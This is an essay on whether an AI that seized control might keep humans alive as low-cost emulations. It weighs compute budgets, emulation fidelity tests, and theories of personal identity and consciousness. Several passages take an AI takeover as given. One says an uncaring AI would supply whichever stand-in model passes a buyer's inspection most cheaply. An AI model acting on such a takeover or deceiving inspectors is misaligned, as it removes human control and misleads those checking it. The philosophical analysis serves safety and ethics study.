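The best-known argument that an AI wouldn't want people at all is *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all of it on Earth to use the matter and energy for other things. A commenter guessed that killing humans would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so a slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AI to spare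 them. The commenter added that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most people and societies would spend much more than that on many minor goals.

Better software would fairly easily bring the power needed within such a budget. Suppose the AI controls the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts. With 20,000 H100s per person, eight billion detailed emulations would draw about 300 trillionths of it. Software that needed only 15 chips per person would cut that to about a fifth of a trillionth. Chips 300 times more efficient would also bring the detailed emulations down to a trillionth, and physics allows far larger improvements. In the long run, an AI that wanted to keep people could run detailed emulations of them within the budget.

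The pressure to simplify would be strongest soon after a takeover, while chips were scarce. The memo, drawing on the *AI 2027* forecast, estimates that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That is enough to run 2,000 people at 20,000 chips each, or 2.7 million at 15 each. Even at a seventh of a chip each, most of humanity would have to wait or run slowly.

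*I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources ..."* is a LessWrong discussion of the objection that an AI could care slightly about something without devoting even a small share of its resources to it. One contributor agrees that an AI might prefer to preserve the Earth and still destroy it because it wants the resources more, but wouldn't call that caring enough to give up a billionth of its resources. The contributor also notes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour existing humans just because they were using the matter first. Such an AI might fill its computers with contented, human-like minds that need little computing power, and none of them would have to be anyone who had lived.

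An AI that cared about the actual people would need much higher fidelity. In its notes on takeover, Redwood Research treats turning people into totally different people without their informed consent as effectively killing them. By that standard, an AI could use a trillionth of its resources to run eight billion low-fidelity stand-ins and still have killed everyone. An AI that had promised people they would survive would also need higher fidelity, because what it owes them depends on what they understood by survival, and few people would have meant a model built from their emails.

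An AI might also keep people because it hopes to trade with another AI, or with a distant civilisation, that would offer something in return for humanity's survival. The fidelity needed would then depend on what the buyer could check. An AI that didn't care about people would have a reason to supply whichever model passed inspection with the least computation, so a buyer who wanted real people would have to examine how the minds worked as well as what they said.

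A superintelligence might also run human minds to experiment on them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once they no longer provide useful information. Reducing the computation each mind needs wouldn't necessarily reduce the total, since the AI could run more minds. The level of detail needed would depend on the question. To learn how a drug changes someone's mood, the AI would need a model that included the receptors the drug acts on. A student model trained only on behaviour has no receptors, so it could at best reproduce the effects already seen in people who took similar drugs.

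Predicting what people will do often takes far less computation than simulating their whole brains. An AI could predict a city's reaction to an announcement from averages, because errors about individuals would tend to cancel out. To predict one person's opinions, it might need little more than the interviews that Park and colleagues collected, though those interviews did not improve predictions of what people did when money was at stake. For harder questions, such as whether a particular general would obey an order he had never imagined receiving, it might have to simulate more of the general's brain.

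An AI that needed only the answer would choose the model that took the least computation to produce it, and that model might not be a person. People hoping to survive as software might not survive if they were run on such a model. But it may be good news for the general that the AI can predict him without running a copy of him.

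## Whether the cheaper version is still the same person

People who hoped to survive as software would need a way to tell whether the model running under their name was still them. Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria for success in brain emulation, from an inventory of the brain's parts to personal identity.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of everything in the brain at a certain size, with its properties and interactions |
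| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of the original's memories and skills |
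| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role and win acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A correct description of the model as a continuation of the original mind |

The roadmap does not examine levels 6a to 6c, which it describes as poorly understood and hard to test. It says that reaching levels 4 and 5 might not be enough to reach them. In the most demanding version of 6a, people who know the person can't tell the model's replies from the person's. At 6c, it would be rational for the original person to care about the model's future as they care about their own.

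Level 5 is less demanding than its name suggests. A model that had lost a third of the person's memories would still have most of them, and even a poor copy could be closer to its original than to anybody else. The order of the levels also makes sense only if builders start from a scan. A model distilled from behaviour could reach level 6a without meeting any of the earlier levels, so success in conversation wouldn't show that it had met them.

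This problem has already come up with fruit flies. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and released a video of a model brain controlling a simulated body. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) objected that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on. The Foundation argues that even a random generator could seem to behave like a fly with such a body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that two weeks after the announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's wiring that could control a digital fly's body.

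A stand-in for a person could mislead the person's friends in the same way. If a large shared model supplies grammar, general knowledge and tact, a pleasant conversation partly tests that model. The Carboncopies Foundation would judge an upload by whether its internal activity matches the living brain's, including when the animal isn't doing a task. It would also check whether the upload carries one individual's memories or synaptic weights.

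### Functional tests

Linssen and Koene (2025), two members of the same foundation, propose a fuller set of tests in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They would give the person and the emulation the same tests and define fidelity as the agreement between their scores.

Some of the tests measure how often the simulated neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how closely cells fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are standard psychological tests of skills such as finding a way through a maze or remembering which letter came up three steps earlier in a sequence. The rest are personal, and include questions about particular memories and the person's field of expertise. The emulation should match the original's low scores as well as the high ones, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

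Engineers could then look for the model that agrees best with the person for a given budget. For instance, halving a simulation's time step roughly doubles the computation, but a step that is too long makes simulated neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't. Network tests could show how long the step can safely be. Linssen and Koene also want the law to set a minimum fidelity, because they worry that cheap emulations could cause mental disorders in people who can't afford better ones.

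Nobody has tried this battery on an emulation. The paper assumes that emulation will work and sets aside whether the result would be the same person. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". Researchers generally can't read the meaning of spikes, and they haven't agreed on which tests to include or what score is good enough. Some brain processes may have effects that only a test designed for them would detect.

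Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body would itself change a person's needs and goals, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. Early testing would help separate errors in the model from the person's reaction to their new life, but it would miss any fault that takes months to develop.

Memory is also hard to test, but because nobody can draw a random sample of another person's memories. The questions have to come from what the person mentioned or wrote down, which is also what a distilled model is most likely to have learned. If a model lacked 1% of a person's memories, questions about 100 memories chosen at random would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one missing memory, and 300 questions would have a 95% chance. Even with a random sample, though, one or two wrong answers in 300 would look like ordinary forgetting.

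### Ordinary variation as a yardstick

A person varies too much over time for a copy to match them spike for spike. Someone who has slept badly or drunk two glasses of wine reacts differently for some hours, but people still consider them the same person. The roadmap applies the same idea to neurons by allowing simulation errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, applies it to behaviour over long periods. Forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can describe the climate. Brunet defines a person's climate as

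P(response | history, context),

the probability of each response given what has happened to the person and the situation they are in. He thinks it is a mistake to compare a copy with what the original actually did six months later, because the original, given the same six months again, would have done something else. The copy only has to behave as the person might have.

The probabilities have to depend on the situation, because overall frequencies can hide large differences. Two people might each lose their temper once a week, one when tired and the other when contradicted. If a copy of the first person lost its temper once a week when contradicted, it would match the original's overall frequency but react to the wrong situations.

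A copy could stay within the person's normal range on each occasion and still differ from them on average. Suppose a woman's reaction time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ, and her copy is slower by σ on average. On any one day, the copy would look like the woman after a bad night's sleep. If testers measured each of them on 25 days, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about σ × √(2/25), or 0.28σ, and the gap would be 3.5 times that. More days of testing would therefore reveal smaller differences. Testers would have to measure the original before the scan, because the scan destroys the brain.

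Hormones and moods are a harder case. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether an emulation needs the body's chemistry. Some researchers argue that a person's temperament and drives depend on it. Others regard moods and hormone levels as passing states and think lasting identity lies in the memories and personality stored in the brain. People's moods ordinarily vary, which supports leaving out any particular mood, but a copy that could never be hungry or tired would fall outside the range of normal life.

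The result of a test also depends on the judge. In Brunet's scheme, a judge tries to tell the copy from the original. If the judge is right with probability a, the copy scores

1 − |2a − 1|.

A copy scores 1 if a judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0.8 if the judge is right 60% of the time. The same copy could score 1 with strangers and 0.2 with a spouse. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges dealt with a candidate copy for weeks or months.

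Friends would probably also notice that a copy had turned cruel long before they noticed that it had forgotten part of its childhood. Brunet cites five experiments in which people treated moral traits as more essential to someone's identity than memories. In a study of 248 carers of patients with neurodegenerative diseases, the loss of moral character did more than memory loss to make carers feel that the patient had become someone else.

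### Small errors in learning

Small errors in the learning rules accumulate because each day's learning builds on the last. Suppose a simplified rule makes somebody 1% more fearful each day than they should be, and the excess carries over. Nobody could detect the change after one day, but after 180 days the person would be about six times (1.01^180) as fearful as they should be. If the errors were random, and as often too low as too high, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 13%. A slightly biased rule is much more dangerous than a noisy one. Real brains have ways of keeping their activity within bounds, which might stop the growth well before it reached sixfold, but only if the model includes them.

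Character also affects what happens to a person. A copy that is slightly too anxious may turn down an invitation and never make the friend who would have calmed it. After a year, its history and temperament would both differ from what the original's would have been, and an observer couldn't easily tell which difference had caused the other. Brunet considers divergence harmless when it comes from living through different events, as it does with identical twins, but it matters when the copy responds to the same events in ways the person wouldn't.

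Brunet conjectures that over long periods, a copy will differ from the original person more noticeably in how it learns and what is at stake for it than in its style or memories. He also suspects that a copy will lose some of the person's caution and commitment if it knows that its operator can undo its mistakes. He once presented this as a theorem but now calls it a conjecture that depends on four assumptions, including that the copy's behaviour responds to what it believes about being reset. He proposes an experiment that varies this belief independently of what the operator actually does, and predicts that the belief will affect the copy's behaviour even though hidden resets won't. If he is right, even an emulation accurate down to every synapse could change character if an AI kept backups of it and told it so.

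### Theories of personal identity

A copy could pass all these tests and still not be the original person, depending on what personal identity consists of. Suppose a woman has died and her friends write to a distilled model of her for a year. The model, which learned from recordings of her behaviour, answers all their questions correctly. When she was six she got lost at a fair, and she never told anyone. The model has no trace of this, but none of her friends asks about it.

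Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the best-known defence of the view that survival depends on psychological continuity. Parfit counts the direct connections between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many connections as ordinarily hold from one day to the next, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks that what matters in survival does too.

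On this theory, losing one memory hardly matters, since most adults have forgotten nearly everything that happened when they were six. But the fair is only one example of what the woman kept to herself. If the recordings captured only 40% of the connections that normally last from one day to the next, the model would not be strongly connected to her. Her friends would notice nothing, because all their questions would be about that 40%. Parfit could still say that part of what matters had survived.

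Parfit also thought any cause of the connections would do, so a memory that the model learned from a recording could count. Other defenders of psychological continuity require a more normal cause, and would deny that the model is her even if it knew about the fair. The model might also know that she once broke her arm but not remember it, as people know facts about their own infancy, and her friends couldn't tell the difference from its correct answers.

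Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism, and that an organism doesn't survive merely because something else acquires its memories. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), ties survival to the continued existence of enough of the same brain to support consciousness. On both views the woman died with her brain, whether or not the model knows about the fair, and even a perfect emulation would not have preserved her. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this, saying that even an exact material copy of a brain might fail criterion 6c.

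Most people think that if surgeons moved someone's brain into another body, the person would go with it, which is a problem for Olson's view. McMahan's view avoids that problem, but he has to explain why keeping the same brain matters when the body keeps replacing the molecules in it. If either view is right, using more computation makes a simulation more like the person without making the person any more likely to survive. An AI that had promised to keep people alive would then have to preserve their bodies, or at least their brains.

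*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them. It notes that some proponents of emulation think any branch created by copying immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death. On the broadest version of this view, the model in the example is a new person who is wrong about whose childhood it remembers, and the woman would not have survived even if no memory were missing. Switching the model off would still kill somebody, and so would ending the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to do most of the work in the economy he describes.

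David Chalmers, in *Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis* (2014), gives arguments for and against the view that a person survives uploading. If a scan left the original alive, the upload would be a second person, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could make the upload the same person as the original. But if engineers replaced 1% of a brain each month with parts that work the same way, it is hard to name a month in which the person would die. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading and less sure about uploading all at once.

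The argument for gradual uploading assumes that every replacement works exactly as the original did. Replacements that used less computation would each lose something. If each of 100 replacements preserved 99% of whatever made the person who they were, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, would remain, although no single loss would have seemed serious.

Chalmers also imagines a superintelligence that reconstructs a dead person from brain scans, writings, recordings and other people's memories. He thinks the result might come close to the original brain's functional organisation. The model in the example falls well short of that, because its training rewarded matching her behaviour, not the organisation that produced it. So someone who accepts reconstruction as a form of survival still has a reason to doubt that this model is her.

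Asking the model whether it is the same person wouldn't help, because its answer would show only that it had kept the original's opinions. One respondent in the biostasis survey wrote that "Identity is as identity does" and pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. A faithful copy of McMahan would presumably deny that it was McMahan.

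### What each saving tends to lose

Running the model on cheaper hardware, or with software that skips idle synapses, loses nothing in principle because the model is the same. If the full model would have been the woman, the faster one would be too. In practice, engineers might also lower the numerical precision or lengthen the time step to save more. They could check the effect by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

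Deleting weak synapses removes some of the information specific to that person. Linssen and Koene point out that if scanning software misses synapses, it could erase or distort memories, which would show up as amnesia about the person's past. Deliberate pruning carries the same risk. The faintest memories would probably go first, and the person is also least likely to have mentioned those before the scan.

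A simulation with simplified neurons can keep every synapse, and so most of what researchers think stores memories. The simplification is more likely to affect how the person changes, because it can lose slow processes inside cells, responses to drugs and some forms of learning. A simulation with no long-term learning would still remember the person's life before it was made, but would forget each day by the next. In Parfit's terms, each day would be connected to that earlier life but hardly at all to the day before. People with severe amnesia live like this, and their families still regard them as the same people, but few would choose to survive this way.

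Replacing whole brain regions with trained substitutes tends to lose responses that the training never covered. A substitute for the regions that handle fear might respond correctly in conversation but wrongly in a fire. If the substitute doesn't learn, that part of the person stays as it was on the day of the scan while the rest keeps changing. Adding a small personal file to a shared model tends to lose what is unusual about the person.

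Distillation on behaviour loses whatever the person never displayed. With the other methods, engineers who kept the original scan could go back and restore what they had left out. A model built only from recordings has no such scan, so if a woman's memory of a fair never showed in the recordings, nobody can recover it once her brain is gone.

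## Whether the cheaper version would be conscious

A model might keep a woman's memories and character, and even count as her on some theory of personal identity, without feeling anything. Suppose one program simulates every neuron in her brain, while another takes shortcuts and gives her friends the same answers with a thousandth of the computation. Even if the detailed program has experiences, the simpler one may have none.

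Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to have a headache. Access consciousness is different: a system has it when it can use its information to reason, talk and act. Both programs would have a lot of access consciousness, since both can describe what is in front of them.

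### Replacing one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gave a well-known argument that the detailed program would share the woman's experiences. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the other components and on outside inputs. The list leaves out what the components are made of, so neurons and chips can share an organisation. Under his principle of organisational invariance, any system whose organisation matches a conscious system's in fine enough detail has the same kind of experiences.

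To argue for this, Chalmers supposes the opposite, that a silicon copy of a man's brain could match every neuron but feel nothing, and looks for an absurd result. Surgeons could turn the man into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. His experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth would switch all his experience on and off, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.

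If experience faded instead, a man partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink at a basketball game where the original man saw bright red uniforms. Yet he would still exclaim at how vivid they were. Joe is rational and paying attention, but he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experience never fades. The philosopher John Searle had suggested that such a man might realise he was going blind while his voice went on calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe could not have that thought, because his remaining neurons and the chips are all doing exactly what the original neurons did.

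This leaves the possibility that the copy sees blue where the man saw red. Suppose that surgeons replace his brain a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Now suppose that the surgeons stop at the earlier of those stages, install the next silicon circuit beside the tissue it duplicates, and add a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour he sees when he looks at an apple, but he wouldn't notice, because the functional organisation of his brain would stay the same. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to accept than Joe's case.

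The dancing qualia argument doesn't rule out that a fast emulation's experience would differ because of its speed alone, since circuits that run at very different speeds can't replace each other. Chalmers thinks a law that made experience depend on speed would be arbitrary.

A more serious objection is that the amount of an experience might shrink while its character stays the same. Bostrom argued in a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*, that two brains in the same painful state contain twice as much pain as one, though neither feels worse. He thinks the amount can also be a fraction, so Joe might have half a unit of exactly the experience the original man had. Joe would then be right that the uniforms look bright red. Flipping the switch might also change only the amount, which nobody could notice. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for the principle, and accepts that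 the principle may be true for other reasons.

Andreas Mogensen answers the argument differently in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. His reply assumes that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure, and he calls the need for this assumption the reply's greatest weakness. These objections weaken the case that a neuron-level emulation would be conscious, but they don't show that silicon can't support experience.

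### How fine the copy has to be

Chalmers requires a description of the brain detailed enough to determine all its behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks a neuron-level description is probably detailed enough and that a coarser one might be.

A neuron-level program can meet this requirement even if one chip does the work of millions of neurons. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does its job. Each person then takes on more neurons, with written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything. The records preserve the organisation, so he expects the experience to survive too. Skipping idle synapses also preserves the organisation, because each neuron's state still depends on the others in the same way.

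Simplified neurons don't copy each cell exactly, so a network of them has the organisation of a slightly different brain. If a living brain with that organisation would be conscious, the principle implies the network would be too, though its experiences might differ slightly from the original person's.

Replacing a whole region is harder to justify, because the substitute's parts don't have to correspond to individual neurons. The substitute keeps the original organisation only if we describe the region as one component with an enormous number of states, and Chalmers doesn't settle whether that description is detailed enough to preserve consciousness.

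Chalmers's argument about Joe also loses force here. Suppose engineers replace the woman's visual cortex with a program that sends the rest of her brain the right spikes. If she then saw nothing, she would be wrong to say that the uniforms looked red. Chalmers accepts that people with blindness denial make such mistakes, but he sets their case aside because their mechanisms are faulty. He can say that all of Joe's mechanisms work as they did before, but he can't say this of the woman, because the program works differently from the cortex it replaced. Distillation on behaviour replaces everything at once, so it need not create a partly replaced person who is mistaken about their experience.

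### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour but, he concludes, has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a series that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds a series that begins with the whole conversation so far. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, and could even work them out from a physiological theory of her.

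He extends the argument to a robot. If its senses record the world in fine, discrete steps, it can receive only a finite number of sequences of sensory input in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each one.

A superintelligence could fill such a table by running a detailed emulation of Bertha and storing her replies. Any thinking would happen while the emulation produced the entries, and a later visitor would hear only a record of it. Block's argument is about intelligence, not experience, but a machine that has no thoughts is unlikely to have feelings. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his reasoning, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in how it uses language, not in its inner workings.

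Nobody could build Block's table, since half an hour of typing at 10 bits a second allows about 10^5,400 different sets of remarks. A model that fits on real hardware has to work out most of its replies, so it must contain some of the structure that makes them sensible. Although Block's machine shows that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee a mind, a compact model of Bertha could therefore still have one.

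### What different theories require

Theories of consciousness disagree about which features of a brain a copy has to share to be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, sorts the theories by the level of description that is critical in each. The table lists the report's five levels from coarse to fine, and the last column applies them to the savings described earlier.

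| Level | What the copy has to share | Savings compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The same responses to the same inputs | All of them, if the responses are accurate |
| Computational | The relevant algorithm, on any hardware | Skipping idle synapses, and perhaps simpler neurons and replaced regions |
| Intrinsic causal structure | The way the system's parts physically affect one another | Probably none on ordinary chips, where even the full emulation may fail |
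| Organismic | The way a living body regulates and maintains itself | Only those that keep a detailed model of the body |
| Organism and environment | The continuing exchange between a body and its surroundings | Only those that also keep a world for the body to act in |

Consciousness could survive the most simplification if global workspace theory is right. On this theory, many specialised processes work unconsciously in parallel and compete to put information into a workspace with limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system. Engineers could therefore replace the unconscious processes with simpler programs and keep the workspace. A model trained only on a person's behaviour might also develop a workspace, but its experiences could be quite unlike that person's.

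How much simplification global workspace theory allows depends on how closely a workspace must resemble the human one. Chandaria and colleagues point out that anyone who asks whether a machine has a global workspace has already taken a view on which human details are essential. They also note a stricter reading of the theory, in which the physical causal structure matters as well as the algorithm. A simulated broadcast on an ordinary chip might not meet that condition.

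### Physical causes and the unfolding argument

Physical structure is central to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated Information Theory* (2021) describes it as the leading theory of consciousness but a minority position among neuroscientists. The theory uses a quantity, Φ, to measure how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. According to *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), the physical basis of consciousness must be a maximum of integrated information, and nothing beyond its causes and effects is needed to account for the content of experience.

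Supporters of integrated information theory usually conclude that an ordinary computer has a very low Φ, even when it perfectly simulates a brain. If so, software shortcuts make little difference, because the detailed program and the simplified one run on the same kind of chip. Hardware could matter a great deal. Some respondents to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* think an emulation might have to run on neuromorphic chips. But existing neuromorphic chips may not satisfy the theory either. Each core of Intel's Loihi 2 updates thousands of simulated neurons in turn, so the neurons don't affect one another directly as living cells do.

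*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes Doerig and colleagues' objection to any theory of this kind. Signals in the brain loop back to where they started, and such loops can give a network a high Φ. For any fixed length of time, a larger network without loops can produce the same outputs by using a fresh copy of every unit at each step. This "unfolded" network has a Φ of zero. Experimenters learn about experience from what people report and do, which would be the same for both networks, so no such experiment could show that only the looped one is conscious.

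Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun urge scientists to move beyond functionalism and behaviourism (cited in *Falsification and consciousness*, 2020). Defenders of the theory can say that people also know about consciousness from their own case. Judging by its title, a paper by Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answers that first-person experience can't rescue these theories (cited in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, 2025). The dispute is about what counts as evidence, so an AI couldn't settle it by running more behavioural tests on the woman's two programs.

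Engineers trying to save computation wouldn't unfold a brain. One second of the baseline simulation has 10,000 steps, so unfolding it would take 10,000 copies of all 86 billion neurons. But other shortcuts could also change the causal structure without changing the behaviour, and behavioural tests wouldn't detect that change either.

### Biological views

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the DeepMind report, defends a view called biological naturalism. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how an organism keeps regulating its body to stay alive. On this view, even a program that tracked every neuron might feel nothing.

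Seth's view builds on that of Searle, who argued that a simulated brain is no more likely to feel pain than a simulated storm is to make anyone wet. Chandaria and colleagues respond that this comparison assumes its conclusion, because if experience depends on the algorithm, running the algorithm produces it, just as simulating addition produces a real sum.

On biological views of consciousness, the answer depends on why life matters. If consciousness depends on how a living body is organised, a more detailed simulation might reproduce that organisation by including metabolism and a body to regulate, but by the roadmap's figures this would need ten million times as much computation as a spiking network. No simulation would be conscious if consciousness requires the living material itself, so simplifying one would lose no experience.

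### Stored, postponed and shared computation

Some shortcuts change when or how often a computation happens, as when a program stores a result and reuses it. The event-driven simulation spends most of its work per spike computing exponentials, and it could look up stored values instead. Bostrom thinks experience depends on large numbers of operations working together, and that a single logic gate or memory readout is far too simple to support it. By that standard, small lookups would not affect whether the simulation is conscious.

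Reusing the activity of a whole brain is different. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes a brain rebuilt from a log of every neuron's activity. Its neurons replay the log regardless of their inputs. Every spike occurs as it did the first time, but no neuron's state depends on any other's, so the brain lacks functional organisation in Chalmers's sense. Bostrom considers a similar case, in which faulty components happen to give the right outputs. On the philosopher Colin Klein's account of computation, such a machine only mimics the program, because its parts no longer respond to their inputs.

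If that is right, an emulated man lives through his morning only once, even if a machine records it and replays it. But engineers could switch his simulated neurons from computing to replaying the recording one at a time, and the activity on that run would be the same at every stage. Anyone who thinks the replay is unconscious has to explain what happened to the experience, as Chalmers asked about Joe.

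Programs can also put off a computation until something needs the result. This is harmless for an idle synapse, because a formula gives exactly the state it would have reached. It could be serious for a person. An AI might skip simulating a man's quiet afternoon alone and, if a friend asked about it later, generate a plausible memory of reading in the garden, which he would sincerely describe even though he never experienced it.

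A less drastic version would compute in detail only what the person was attending to, and leave the edges of their vision as a rough sketch until they looked there. On global workspace theory, this should remove little of their conscious experience, because information outside the workspace isn't conscious anyway. On recurrent processing theory, however, signals looping within the sensory areas are enough for experience, so replacing them with a sketch could remove part of what the person sees.

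Sharing computation raises the question of how many minds there are. If two copies of a person are in identical states, a machine could save half the work by running one computation for both. Bostrom argues that two separate runs contain two experiences. If they contained only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the copy's suffering would be no reason to object. The universe may also be infinite and already contain every possible brain state, in which case, on that view, no action could add pain or pleasure.

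Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves to find the point at which one mind becomes two. The halves become separate minds once each could respond to its own inputs without the other. Merging two identical runs does the reverse, leaving one experience instead of two. In practice, merging would usually save computation only briefly. The thousand plumbers in Hanson's example start the morning identical but soon go to different jobs and need separate computations.

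On Bostrom's account, performing each basic operation twice adds no experience, because the duplicates rejoin at once, but running a complete, isolated second copy of the person as a backup would double whatever they felt, including any pain. Bostrom also suggests that if a builder saved energy by using unreliable parts, a run might contain only 0.85 of a mind, even if it happened to get every step right.

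Using one shared model with a small file for each person doesn't merge people in this way, as long as the machine runs the model separately for each of them. Chandaria and colleagues report that Chalmers (2026) thinks a chatbot user is best understood as talking to a particular instance or thread of conversation, not to the underlying model. By analogy, one model could support eight billion subjects.

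### Decisions under uncertainty

Anyone choosing between a detailed emulation and a cheap one may have to act without knowing which theory is right. Chandaria and colleagues estimate the probability that a system is conscious as

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅,

where each w is the probability that a given level is the critical one and each p is the probability that the system has what that level requires. Their full model also links the levels, so that evidence about one affects the others. For current language models, the answer ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weight the theories and read the evidence. They present that range as a test of sensitivity to assumptions, not as a measurement.

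Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the behavioural level 10%, the computational level 50% and the three finer levels 40%, and thinks ordinary chips can't satisfy the finer ones. An accurate neuron-level emulation would then have a 60% chance of being conscious. A distilled model with a 20% chance of keeping the right algorithm would have a 20% chance of being conscious, with 10 percentage points coming from each of the first two levels.

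If the distilled model needed 1/300 as much computation, an AI trying to create as much experience as possible would still choose it, because the same resources would produce about 100 times as much expected experience. But a woman who wanted to go on having experiences herself would choose the emulation.

The model's claims to be conscious would be weak evidence that it is. Chandaria and colleagues note that current AI systems are built to reproduce human conversation, so they show signs of feeling whether or not they feel anything. The problem is worse for a model trained to imitate one person. The absence of these signs can also mislead, since people with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't show it.

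*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the view that emulations are more likely than machine-learning systems to have subjective experience, but less likely to arrive first. A model distilled from a person's behaviour is a machine-learning system, so the higher estimate doesn't automatically apply to it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an emulation named Emma and argues that she would deserve serious moral consideration, even though science may never rule out that consciousness requires biology. Scientists in the story have strong assurances that her experiences match those of a biological counterpart. Those assurances wouldn't necessarily hold if simpler programs replaced half of her brain.

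Moral status may also require more than consciousness. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), it is more controversial to claim that consciousness alone is enough than to claim that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough. A cheaper model that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything might therefore have a weaker claim to protection. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts digital minds by traits that an outside observer can check and leaves open whether they have experiences, so its count could include both of the woman's programs.

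### Predictors that might be people

An AI trying only to predict someone would face the opposite risk, of creating a person by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* that the most accurate model of a human being may be detailed enough to be a person itself, even if it isn't the same person. If the AI asked such a model whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reason the human would. An AI searching for the best explanation of someone's behaviour might test trillions of such models and delete the ones that failed. Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computer "mind crime", and gives the example of an AI that experiments on simulated people and then destroys them.

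Yudkowsky considers the objection that a predictor would use abstractions, which wouldn't be conscious. He answers that nobody knows this, since an abstract element still takes part in the computation. Some models do seem too sparse to worry about. A commenter on the post noted that novelists imagine their characters' suffering in some detail, but guessed that the characters are not detailed enough to be people.

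Yudkowsky proposes that an AI apply a test, the nonperson predicate, before running a model. The test must return 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 means that the model is definitely not a person. He says he has no useful test of this kind. Butnaru, a commenter on LessWrong, added that the test must not itself involve mind crime, which rules out running the model to see whether it suffers.

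A person hoping to survive as software needs a test with the opposite bias, one that approves a model only if it is definitely conscious. Because theories of consciousness disagree, many simplified models would probably pass neither test. An AI that took both risks seriously would not use such a model to keep somebody alive or to predict their behavior.

A predictor's designer might instead try to rule out suffering. Chandaria and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that suffering requires four things: consciousness, a model of oneself as the subject, negative states, and an inability to recognise those states as mere representations. If designers could reliably remove any one of them, the predictor couldn't suffer. But a general's response to humiliation may depend on his feeling it as his own, so a model without that feeling might predict him badly.
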